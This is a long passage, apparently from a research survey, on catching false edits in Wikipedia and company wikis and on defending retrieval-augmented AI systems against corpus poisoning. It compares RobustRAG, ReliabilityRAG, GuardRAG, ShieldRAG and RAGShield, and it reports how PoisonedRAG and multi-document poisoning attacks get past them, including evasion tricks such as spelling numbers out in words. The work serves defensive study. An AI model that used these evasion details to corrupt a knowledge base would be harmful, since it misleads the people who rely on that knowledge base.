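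In a hypothetical category of edits, 60% are false, and people revert only 10% of the false edits and 2% of the true ones. A perfectly trained model would give each edit a score of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. That is about the average for all edits in the 2022 test, so these edits would look ordinary. More training data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the score is already the correct probability that such an edit is reverted.

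ClueBot NG avoids part of the problem because people label its training examples directly. But if an edit changes a year to another plausible one and cites no source, a reviewer would have to look up the year to know that it was wrong.

Relying on editor information also has drawbacks. On Wikipedia, ORES flagged unregistered editors' changes at 20 times the rate of registered editors' changes, although people reverted them only about 8 times as often. The newer multilingual model flagged them 9.5 times as often. An honest newcomer's edits are therefore more likely to be flagged, and an attacker can reduce that chance by using an old account. In a company wiki, where nearly every editor is a known employee with a legitimate account, editor information would probably be of little help in identifying false edits. A model would also have far fewer reverted edits to learn from.

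WikiTrust, which Thomas Adler, Luca de Alfaro and others developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz, estimated trust for individual words. An editor's reputation rose when later editors kept their text and fell when others quickly undid it. New words started with a level of trust based on their author's reputation and gained more each time a reputable editor revised the page and left them in place. WikiTrust displayed low-trust words on a coloured background. Kumar, West and Leskovec note in *Disinformation on the Web* that research has found edits by low-reputation authors more likely to be poor, which supports WikiTrust's basic premise.

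A system like this would suit an AI reader, which could discount a value that a new editor changed an hour ago. But the value becomes more trusted as other people edit the page, even if they only fix a comma. A false year that survives long enough would eventually look as reliable as the true one did. Deleting a qualifier, such as the legal-hold exception on the backup page, also leaves no new words for the system to colour.

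### Tests with planted errors

Some researchers have tested Wikipedia's whole system for catching errors, including its human editors, by planting errors and waiting. Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted several that he expected to last for some time, including claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all his errors within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

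This result is less impressive than it looks, because a patroller who catches one false claim can open the list of that account's edits and undo the rest. If Halavais made his changes from one account, a single discovery could have exposed all of them. In that case, the test shows that at least one error was easy to find, but not how long each would have lasted on its own.

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) describes a test in which the philosopher P.D. Magnus added short invented claims, which he called fibs, to articles about philosophers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008), volunteers fixed between a third and a half of the fibs within 48 hours. The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. These times cover only the fibs that somebody caught, so they don't show how long a typical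 fib would last.

The raw notes in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* list 36 fibs. Volunteers reverted 15, flagged another 3 and left 18 in place. The 15 reversals came from at most nine separate discoveries, because some editors removed several fibs in a group. One editor removed fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green roughly five hours after Magnus had added them. Another removed three more in the order Magnus had entered them, each after about 44 minutes.

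Plausibility therefore doesn't fully explain which fibs survived. The fib that Malcolm bred orchids in his home greenhouse was believable but disappeared along with the other two, while a claim that J.M.E. McTaggart's antique collection included the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose survived. Luck also played a part. Nobody questioned a fib about David Hume's wrestling for nearly 52 hours, until an unrelated vandal added obscene nonsense to the article. The editor who cleaned that up flagged the fib two minutes later.

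Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", even though Wikipedia now had better detection models and a different community of editors. The newer models may have reduced the work of patrolling or caught more of the obvious vandalism, but this is evidence that they did little to help catch small false claims.

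Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, planted errors in 30 articles and reported that 63% of them lasted for weeks or months. This is consistent with Magnus's result, in which between half and two thirds of the fibs were still there after 48 hours. Kohs's figure suggests that an error that survives the first few days often stays for a long time. Both samples are small. With Magnus's 36 fibs, a true correction rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds could easily have produced the observed half.

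Magnus's fibs were also easier to catch than many real corruptions because they were new sentences without a source, which patrollers routinely challenge. If someone instead changes 1912 to 1921 in a sentence that already has a footnote, the false year appears to have a source. To find the mistake, a volunteer has to open the source or notice that another article gives a different year. None of these tests measured how often volunteers do that.

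### Hoax articles

The planted errors were small additions to real articles, but some people write entire articles about subjects they invented, much as the researchers behind bixonimania did outside Wikipedia. Revert-risk models can't check a new article because it has no earlier version to compare it with. Automoderator skips new pages, according to Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* page for the tool. Instead, patrollers review new articles and flag suspected hoaxes for discussion and possible deletion.

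In 2016 Kumar and colleagues published a study of 21,218 articles that had gone through this process on the English Wikipedia and turned out to be hoaxes. Patrollers looked at 80% of all new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. The team measured how long each hoax lasted between that first review and the moment someone flagged it:

| Time after the first review | Share of hoaxes flagged |
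|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | 99% |

Wikipedia catches far more hoaxes in their first hour than in the following year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, earned Wikipedia's "good article" label and kept it for about five years. The table overstates how well Wikipedia catches hoaxes, because it can only include those that somebody eventually found.

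Most hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers, with a median of three views a day, but 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each. Page views are a poor measure of the risk now, since an AI system may copy a page once and use it to answer many people.

To find out what helped a hoax survive, the team compared ordinary articles with successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged five or more views a day, and failed hoaxes, which were caught at the first review.

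| Feature | Ordinary articles | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or other formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Other articles already mentioned the title | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Creator had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

Successful hoaxes were longer and looked more like normal Wikipedia articles. The hoaxers may also have planted mentions of their subjects in other articles first. When another article mentioned the subject of a successful hoax before the hoax was created, the first mention was less than an hour old in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for ordinary articles. Unregistered users had added 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for ordinary articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers. A later reader, or an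 AI system that checks whether other pages mention a subject, would treat these mentions as independent support.

The team trained a classifier on ten features covering the article's appearance, its links, earlier mentions and its creator's history. It was right 92% of the time on equal numbers of successful hoaxes and ordinary articles. Hoaxes are much rarer in normal use. If 1 new article in 100 were a hoax, and the classifier got 8% of both hoaxes and ordinary articles wrong, only about one in ten of the articles it flagged would be a hoax. It was also less accurate on the cases that people find difficult, and separated real hoaxes from true articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes 76% of the time.

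The classifier flagged a Wikipedia article about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur named Steve Moertel, which had been online for 6 years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

The paper also tested how well people could spot hoaxes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw 320 pairs of articles, each containing a successful hoax and a real article. The set of hoaxes and the set of real articles had similar length and formatting. Ten people judged each pair without searching the web or following links. They chose the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was right on 86% of the same pairs.

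People tended to suspect short articles and those with few links, even though the hoaxes in these pairs were longer on average. The classifier had information that the judges couldn't see, such as the creator's history, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better at judging the articles themselves. When it used only an article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing and well below the human score. The judges also weren't patrollers, who can look up sources and check an author's record.

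These results concern invented subjects. The study left out false claims in otherwise accurate articles because Wikipedia has no label that researchers could use to find them. The best-known example of such a claim is in the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, which for four months in 2005 falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. After Wikipedia corrected it, the false version stayed up for another three weeks on two sites that had copied the article. A company that imports Wikipedia pages into its own knowledge base can also keep a false claim after Wikipedia has corrected it.

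### Citations to retracted papers

Edit scoring starts when someone makes an edit, so it can't respond when a fact changes outside Wikipedia. For example, when a journal retracts a paper because of errors or fraud, the Wikipedia sentence that cites it stays the same.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), a study led by Haohan Shi of Northwestern University, measured how long corrections take. It found 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors had added just over half of these citations before the retraction. Editors added another fifth after the retraction without warning readers. Just over a quarter came with a note that the paper had been retracted.

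For citations added before the paper was retracted, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days (about five years) in the health sciences, and 2,720 days (more than seven years) in the life sciences. An assistant that answers medical questions from Wikipedia is therefore relying on it in a field where corrections are slower.

The study used a survival model to estimate how different factors change the rate at which uncorrected citations get fixed. Citations were fixed faster when the paper was free to read, had attracted attention on Twitter, or had been described as controversial in the Wikipedia article from the start. They were fixed more slowly when other researchers cited the paper often, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

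Citations flagged by RetractionBot also got fixed sooner. This program compares the papers cited on Wikipedia with a database of retractions and flags any matches. It can't judge whether a paper is right, so it relies on the journal's decision to retract. The same method could work for a company wiki wherever there is an official record to check against, such as the current retention policy. Someone still has to decide what to do about each flag, because other evidence may still support the sentence.

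### AI-written articles

Language models have made it much easier to write articles that get past a first review. The English Wikipedia has responded with rules about how people produce text. In August 2025 its editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if a language model clearly wrote it and nobody reviewed it. The signs include leftover chatbot remarks addressed to the user and references to works that don't exist. Under a November 2025 guideline, editors should not generate new articles from scratch with language models. In March 2026 a stricter rule banned using them to generate or rewrite article text, except for copy-editing one's own writing and for translation.

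These rules let a patroller remove an unreviewed article without first disproving every claim in it. This helps because a model can generate such an article in seconds, but checking it can take hours. The rules don't test whether an article is true, since model-written articles can be accurate and people also enter false dates.

The available evidence on AI text mostly measures how much of it there is. In 2024 Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran two AI-text detectors on recently created articles. The detectors, calibrated to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, flagged more than 5% of new English ones. The flagged articles were often of lower quality, and some were self-promotional. These results suggest that patrollers' workload is growing, but they don't show how many of the articles contained false claims.

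The hoax study suggests which clues will weaken. Failed hoaxes in 2016 consisted almost entirely of plain text, and people relied on length and links when guessing which articles were hoaxes. A language model can now produce a long article with the right headings, links and footnotes, so a polished appearance is no longer much evidence of effort or knowledge. The age of the creator's account and mentions of the subject in older articles are harder to fake, because they depend on what happened before the article existed. Footnotes now need more careful checking. Software can often detect citations to web pages or journal articles that don't exist, but if a footnote names a real and obscure book, a patroller has to find a copy to learn whether it supports the claim.

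## Comparing documents with one another

A plausible falsehood can still contradict another document. If someone changes the backup period on one wiki page from 90 days to 60 and four other pages still give 90, software can detect the mismatch without any other information about backups. The comparison works on private facts that were not in any model's training data, and on edits too small to noticeably change an embedding. But the knowledge base has to contain the same fact more than once, and most of the other copies have to be right.

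### One answer per passage

A persuasive falsehood can affect how the model reads the other passages in the same prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that avoids this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. The model replies "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help, and the system then combines the answers.

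For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. Another version builds the final answer word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives that word when reading each passage, and it normally picks the word with the highest total. No probability exceeds 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

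The keyword version can lose true information even without an attack. When it has ten useful answers, its default settings for short answers keep only keywords that appear in at least two of them. If ten pages give the backup period and only one mentions the exception for legal holds, the exception is left out of the final answer.

### What the certificate guarantees

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG will answer correctly whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The attacker may know the whole system, including the model and the question. If a is the correct answer and M(r, a) is the score of a response r, the certificate is a number τ such that

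M(r, a) ≥ τ

for every response r that the attacker could cause. When M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that the system is always right on that question.

The proof is simple for a majority vote. An attacker who controls k′ passages has only k′ votes, so they can't overturn the correct answer if it leads by more than k′ votes among the remaining honest passages.

For example, a system retrieves ten passages about backups. Six give the correct figure of 90 days, two give an outdated figure of 30 days, and two contain nothing useful. Someone then changes the figure to 30 days on some of the six correct pages.

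| Correct pages edited | Votes for 90 days | Votes for 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 90 days wins |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 90 days wins |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 30 days wins |

Each edit moves a vote from one side to the other and cuts the lead by two, so the certificate covers one edit but not two. Planting new documents is less efficient, because a new passage only pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the two lowest-ranked passages are the ones that contain no answer, planting two passages still leaves a 6–4 majority for 90 days.

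The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls no more than k′ of the retrieved passages, and nothing in the system checks this. It also requires more useful honest passages than malicious ones. The calculation starts from clean passages and a known correct answer, so it can measure a system on test questions but can't certify an answer to a live question. In live use, a wide lead shows that one or two passages didn't decide the result, but the majority could still be wrong.

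Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with small models on questions with ten web pages each, of which an attacker could replace one. They certified correct answers to 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 36% of the Natural Questions. An uncertified answer isn't necessarily easy to attack. On the Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 37% or 38% of the time without a defence, and between 5% and 12% of the time with RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

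### Finding the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with one answer per document, but uses the answers only to decide which documents to keep. It compares every pair of answers with an entailment check, then builds a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins any two documents whose answers contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set, and gives those documents to the model in full.

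When consistent sets tie for largest, the system prefers the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. In the paper's example, an attacker has corrupted two of five documents, and {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, so the system chooses {1, 2, 3}. Checking every possible set takes milliseconds for up to 20 documents. For larger searches, the system instead draws small random groups, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compares the groups' answers.

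Keeping whole documents preserves more detail than keeping keywords. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from clean documents, a judging model gave them an average of 80 points out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG. A page that mentions the legal-hold exception doesn't contradict a page that just says 90 days, so both would be kept, even if someone had deleted the exception from the second page.

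Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them. The proof also requires the entailment model's chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers to be below μ/m, where m is the number of honest documents and μ is less than one half. This error rate must therefore be under 6.25% with ten documents, two of them malicious, and under 1.25% with 50 documents, ten of them malicious. Adding documents strengthens the guarantee only if the entailment model also becomes more accurate. The model in the paper is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures cover all kinds of error, but they give little reason to assume that the condition holds.

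Shen and colleagues mainly tested their defence against prompt injection, but they report similar trends for false facts. With an attack on one of ten documents, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 60% to 65% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the defence, compared with 31% to 41% without it.

Preferring higher-ranked documents makes sense on the web, where search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. In a company wiki, a high rank may only mean that the page closely matches the question, and the page keeps its rank after someone changes a fact in it.

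### Agreement as a warning sign

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG trust the largest group that agrees. *GuardRAG* describes a system that does the opposite and removes the tightest group, on the theory that an attacker wrote it. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest by their embeddings. It gives each cluster a suspicion score:

S = relevance to the question × ln(size + 1) × compactness

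It then deletes the highest-scoring cluster with at least three passages.

The paper compares the defences on Natural Questions, with three or five PoisonedRAG texts planted per question. Every defence received the same ten retrieved passages. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama 2 13B, 3 planted | Llama 2 13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
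| None | 22% | 40% | 68% | 80% |
| RobustRAG | 24% | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14% | 37% | 14% | 30% |
| GuardRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The defences that rely on a majority performed poorly even when only three of the ten passages were false. The other seven were uncorrupted, but many of them probably didn't contain the answer, so they couldn't help outweigh the false ones. GuardRAG also used only 7.7 seconds and 408 model tokens per question, while the other two used 11 to 12 seconds and about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens.

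This test favours GuardRAG because PoisonedRAG texts for the same question closely resemble one another. When an attacker used feedback from the defence to choose texts that looked less alike, the attack succeeded 23% of the time. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, GuardRAG deleted so many of them that accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

Removing near-duplicates could make matters worse when the corruption is a small edit. GuardRAG treats passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 as duplicates and keeps only the higher-ranked one. Changing a number usually leaves the similarity above that level. If a search returned both a correct page and a copy with a false number, GuardRAG would probably discard the lower-ranked one without comparing the numbers.

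### Searching again for each answer

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's first answers by running new searches on them. It first drops retrieved passages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many, and has the model answer from each remaining passage. It then searches again with each candidate answer, excluding the passages it has already used. The model picks out well-supported evidence from the new results and combines it with information about the subject that it writes out from its training.

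Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question, drawn from three attacks. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker's answer appeared 5% of the time under ShieldRAG, 58% under RobustRAG and 64% without a defence. ShieldRAG's accuracy was 77%.

The same model answered 81% of these questions correctly without any documents. On the other two datasets, ShieldRAG's accuracy under attack was also within two points of the model's accuracy from memory. Under heavy poisoning, the system therefore did about as well as it would have without the knowledge base. The second search probably contributed something, because accuracy was still 68% when the researchers removed the step in which the model writes down its own knowledge. But the second search also returned planted text for 58% of the questions. ShieldRAG calls the model nine times per question on average and takes almost five times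 as long as ordinary RAG.

Excluding the first set of passages creates a problem for private facts. If only one page gives the backup period, the system uses that page to form a candidate answer and then excludes it from the evidence. The fact isn't in the model's training data either, so the model would probably fail to answer even when the page is correct.

### A register of claims

The systems above compare documents only after someone asks a question. RAGShield, the system that Patil built for tax and benefits guidance, compares claims when a document enters the knowledge base and again when a search retrieves it. It extracts each number as a claim with four parts:

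- **Entity:** what the number is about, such as the standard deduction.
- **Attribute:** which case it applies to, such as single filers.
- **Value:** the number itself, such as 15,000.
- **Unit:** dollars or per cent, for instance.

The extractor uses about 120 hand-written patterns to recognise entities and 16 to recognise attributes. If a sentence contains an amount but doesn't name its subject, the extractor takes the subject from a nearby sentence. The system stores the results in a register, looks up what other sources give for the same entity, attribute and unit, and labels the claim:

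| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Verified | at least two other sources exist, and more than 80% of them agree |
| Disputed | at least two other sources exist, and some but not enough agree |
| Suspicious | no other source agrees, or the only other source disagrees |
| Unverified | fewer than two other sources exist, and none disagrees |

If a new page gives the standard deduction as $15,500 and three others give $15,000, the system treats the new claim as suspicious because none of the other pages agrees with it. It replaces a suspicious or disputed passage with one that has the majority value. A separate check flags changes outside the months when an agency normally announces new figures. Together, these steps add about 8 milliseconds per question.

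Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority. He generated 430 attacks, raising amounts by $1 to $1,000 or lowering them by about 3% to imitate the previous year's values. RAGShield caught all 430, while a detector based on embeddings missed 82% of them.

The perfect score applies to a narrow test. The register held 199 kinds of claim, and Patil attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. The system had nothing to compare for the other 113. He had also expanded the patterns while working on the same publications. The first 45 patterns linked only 40% of the amounts to an entity, and the final system linked 99.8%. A new collection, such as a company wiki, would need its own patterns and would probably start closer to 40%.

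Patil also wrote the attacks himself, and all 430 kept the number format that the extractor recognises. Of his 139 attempts to evade the extractor, 43 succeeded, for example by spelling out the number in words. In all 43, the extractor failed to find the value. The system covers only numbers, so it can't detect a changed name or a deleted exception.

The paper gives little evidence about false alarms. RAGShield raised none on 100 Wikipedia passages, but those passages contained no tax figures for it to check. The tax publications had 2,205 amounts grouped under 199 kinds of claim, an average of 11 each. Some probably come from worked examples and differ for legitimate reasons.

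Finally, the register helps only if enough of its other copies are correct. In a smaller test with three sources per claim, RAGShield caught 83% of attacks when all three sources were correct and 46% when all three were false. It therefore missed some attacks even with a clean register.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

A language model can compare claims without hand-written patterns. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes a fact from one article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against it. A language model assesses whether the passages really conflict, and the system shows a person the possible contradictions with the evidence.

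Researchers estimated from a random sample, which people checked with CLAIRE's help, that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The share of facts that are false may differ, because one statement in a contradictory pair may be true, and the estimate doesn't count false statements that nothing else contradicts.

People still have to decide whether two statements really conflict, since the statements may refer to different dates or definitions, and then find out which one is wrong. On a set of real Wikipedia contradictions, the best fully automatic system had an AUC of 0.751, about halfway between guessing (0.5) and perfect separation (1). Experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE.

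### Estimating which sources to believe

Truth discovery is a family of methods for choosing between conflicting claims by estimating how reliable each source is. A source is reliable if it mostly makes true claims, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Neither is known at the start, so the method alternates between them:

1. Give every source the same reliability.
2. Calculate the probability of each claimed value from the sources that support it.
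3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing much.

In a common version of step 2, a source with accuracy A adds this weight to the value it supports:

w = ln( nA / (1 − A) )

Here, n is the number of possible false values. The probability of a value is proportional to e raised to the sum of its weights. Suppose there are ten possible false values for the backup period. A policy page with 99% accuracy gives 90 days, and two old team pages with 60% accuracy each give 30 days. Then e raised to the sum of the weights is 990 for 90 days, 15 × 15 = 225 for 30 days, and 1 for each of the nine values that no page gives. The probability of 90 days is 990/1,224, or 81%, even though two of the three pages give 30 days.

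*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Its model also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that extraction errors don't count against the page.

The method works best against sources that are often wrong. It is weaker against in-place edits, which corrupt sources that are otherwise good. If a page makes 50 correct claims and someone falsifies one of them, the page is still 98% accurate, so the method rates the false claim as more credible. The method also fails when most pages repeat the same falsehood, because it then rates that falsehood as probably true and lowers its reliability estimates for the pages that contradict it.

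### Facts stated only once

When a knowledge base states a fact only once, there is nothing to compare it with. Patil rebuilt RobustRAG from its published description and tested it on 100 altered figures in a mixed collection, and it let 88 through. He explains that an edited passage is often the only one on its subject, so the search returns no majority to outvote it.

A second copy reveals a conflict but doesn't identify the false value. If someone edits one of two pages before the system builds its register, comparing them gives equal reason to suspect either page. With three copies, a majority vote can identify the correct value if at least two copies are correct.

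Keeping more copies also means more pages to update. If the company extends its retention period from 30 days to 90 and updates only one of four pages, a majority vote rejects the correct page and restores the old value. Giving more weight to recent pages can reduce this problem, but it also helps an attacker who presents a falsehood as an update.

### Sources that copy one another

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact, the chance that three independent pages are all wrong is 0.1%. If two of the pages copied the third, the chance is 10%, but a voting system counts three votes in both cases.

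Copied text is common in company wikis and on the web, and an agent's saved note may later look like separate support for the page it came from. Patil defines independent sources as ones that publish through different channels, but in his tax experiment he counted passages from the same agency's publications as separate sources. Comparing these passages is enough to catch an edit to one of them, but not a mistake the agency repeated in all of them.

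Shared mistakes can reveal copying, because two pages with the same unusual error probably have a common origin. Agreement on a correct fact, such as the capital of France, is weaker evidence because the pages may have got it from anywhere. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) built this idea into truth discovery in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, so that copied claims count for less. The method works best when the pages share several known errors. A single false retention period on three otherwise accurate pages provides little evidence of copying.

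### Falsehoods spread across many documents

An attacker who can write several documents can create the agreement that these systems look for. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested an attack that spreads support for one false claim across several documents that each look plausible alone. They ran it on 108 combinations of datasets, search methods, databases and answering models, then used regression to estimate each factor's average effect on the attack's success rate.

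| Change to the system | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Adding a second, clean copy of the database | −8 percentage points |
| Poisoning that second copy too | +11 percentage points |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +8 percentage points |
| Searching by links between documents instead of by keywords | −6 percentage points |

The second database helped while it was clean, but poisoning it as well more than cancelled the benefit. Companies that keep synchronised copies of a wiki could easily have this problem, because a planted document would automatically spread to every copy.

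Pereira and colleagues also scored how openly each planted document promoted the false claim. The score classed most of the text as normal but flagged far more of the text from a more direct attack. They designed the score themselves and didn't test RobustRAG or GuardRAG, so the experiment doesn't show how often this attack would defeat those defences.

Retrieving more passages can still make a system that relies on votes more vulnerable. In RobustRAG's tests, going from two passages to 20 raised the share of answers that Xiang and colleagues could certify, because they allowed the attacker only one passage and nearly all the extra ones were honest. In the attack discussed here, however, a wider search was more likely to retrieve several planted documents together.

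## Checking claims against outside evidence

An outside source can expose a falsehood that a knowledge base states only once or repeats on every page. Fact-verification systems search for such sources automatically. Researchers designed most of them to check chatbot answers or news claims, but the same procedure works on a sentence in a knowledge base.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose someone changes a year in an encyclopedia article so that it reads, "Laika, a stray dog from Moscow, flew on Sputnik 2 in November 1958 and became the first animal to orbit the Earth, a remarkable achievement." The flight took place in November 1957. A typical system checks the sentence in five steps:

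1. A language model splits the sentence into single claims.
2. It sets aside anything that evidence can't settle, such as an opinion.
3. It writes a search query for each remaining claim and collects pages.
4. An entailment check compares each claim with what the search found.
5. The system combines the separate verdicts into one for the whole sentence.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
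| Laika was a stray dog from Moscow | several pages agree | supported |
| Laika flew on Sputnik 2 | several pages agree | supported |
| Sputnik 2 flew in November 1958 | pages give 3 November 1957 | refuted |
| Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth | several pages agree | supported |
| The flight was a remarkable achievement | no search | opinion |

If the sentence isn't split into separate claims, a model could find a page that supports nearly everything in it and overlook that the page doesn't support the year. But each claim also has to make sense by itself. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to split chatbot answers, replace pronouns with names, and restore any times, causes or comparisons that the split removed. A careless splitter could reduce "Backups are kept for 90 days unless there is a legal hold" to "Backups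 are kept for 90 days", and the system would check the wrong claim.

In their search prompt, they asked for names, dates and quantities, plus enough context to distinguish similar people or events. They took the top 30 results for each claim, kept only pages from 1,397 approved domains, such as government, university and newspaper sites, and used at most ten pages.

The last step can apply a strict rule, which marks a sentence false if any of its claims is refuted, or it can report the share of claims that are supported. The Laika sentence would fail the strict rule but have a support score of 75%. Only the strict rule is much use for finding a single altered detail.

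Niwa and colleagues tested how well models judge claims with different amounts of help. The score below, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information) and averages the results. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Evidence given to the model | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.78 | 0.76 |
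| Up to ten pages, including that passage | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Evidence helped both models considerably, but they still made many mistakes even when they were given the right passage. Four smaller models tended to accept a claim when the prompt also contained the full answer it came from. For one of them, LLM-jp-4, the share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The true sentences around a false one can therefore make it look better supported, so it is probably safer to show a small checker the claim and the outside evidence without the rest of the page.

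### FEVER, FActScore and SAFE

FEVER, a dataset released in 2018, made checking claims against outside evidence a standard research task. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia, and a system had to label each claim and find the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. The original baseline system got both right for 32% of the claims.

FActScore (2023) applied the idea to long texts written by language models. It splits a text into n single claims and computes

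FActScore = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[claim i is supported by the source]

Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT. SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of a fixed source. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76 cases.

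FEVER and FActScore both treat Wikipedia as correct. That is reasonable for grading a chatbot, but a system that checks Wikipedia against itself can find only contradictions between Wikipedia's pages.

### Small verifiers and large models

Checking every claim in a large knowledge base with a top model can be expensive, so researchers have trained small models for the entailment step alone. MiniCheck, a family of such models from 2024, learned mainly from artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims.

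The main benchmark for this step is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each example consists of a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. A checker doesn't have to search for evidence or decide whether the document is true. Checkers are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

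In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their own product with the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The table combines their figures with older ones from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026).

| Checker | Size | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
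| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5% |

Small verifiers can therefore match much larger general models on this test. Hobbs and Hinson also ran an unnamed frontier model by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6% and GauntletScore scored 80.0% on that sample, a difference well within the margin of error.

Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on the benchmark's own development set, so its result is less impressive than it looks. They also report a large lead over MiniCheck on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where MiniCheck scored exactly 50%. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) measured MiniCheck at about 90% macro-F1 on a sample of SciFact. A gap that large suggests a difference in set-up, such as how each group entered the claims and documents into the model.

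Similar scores can also hide different errors. On the sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson measured these rates:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost model A | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Low-cost model B | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The last column is recall when the task is to find corruption. The low-cost models miss a third of the unsupported claims. The frontier model misses only a fifth, but it rejects twice as many supported claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also found that a low-cost model and a frontier model were equally accurate but made different mistakes.

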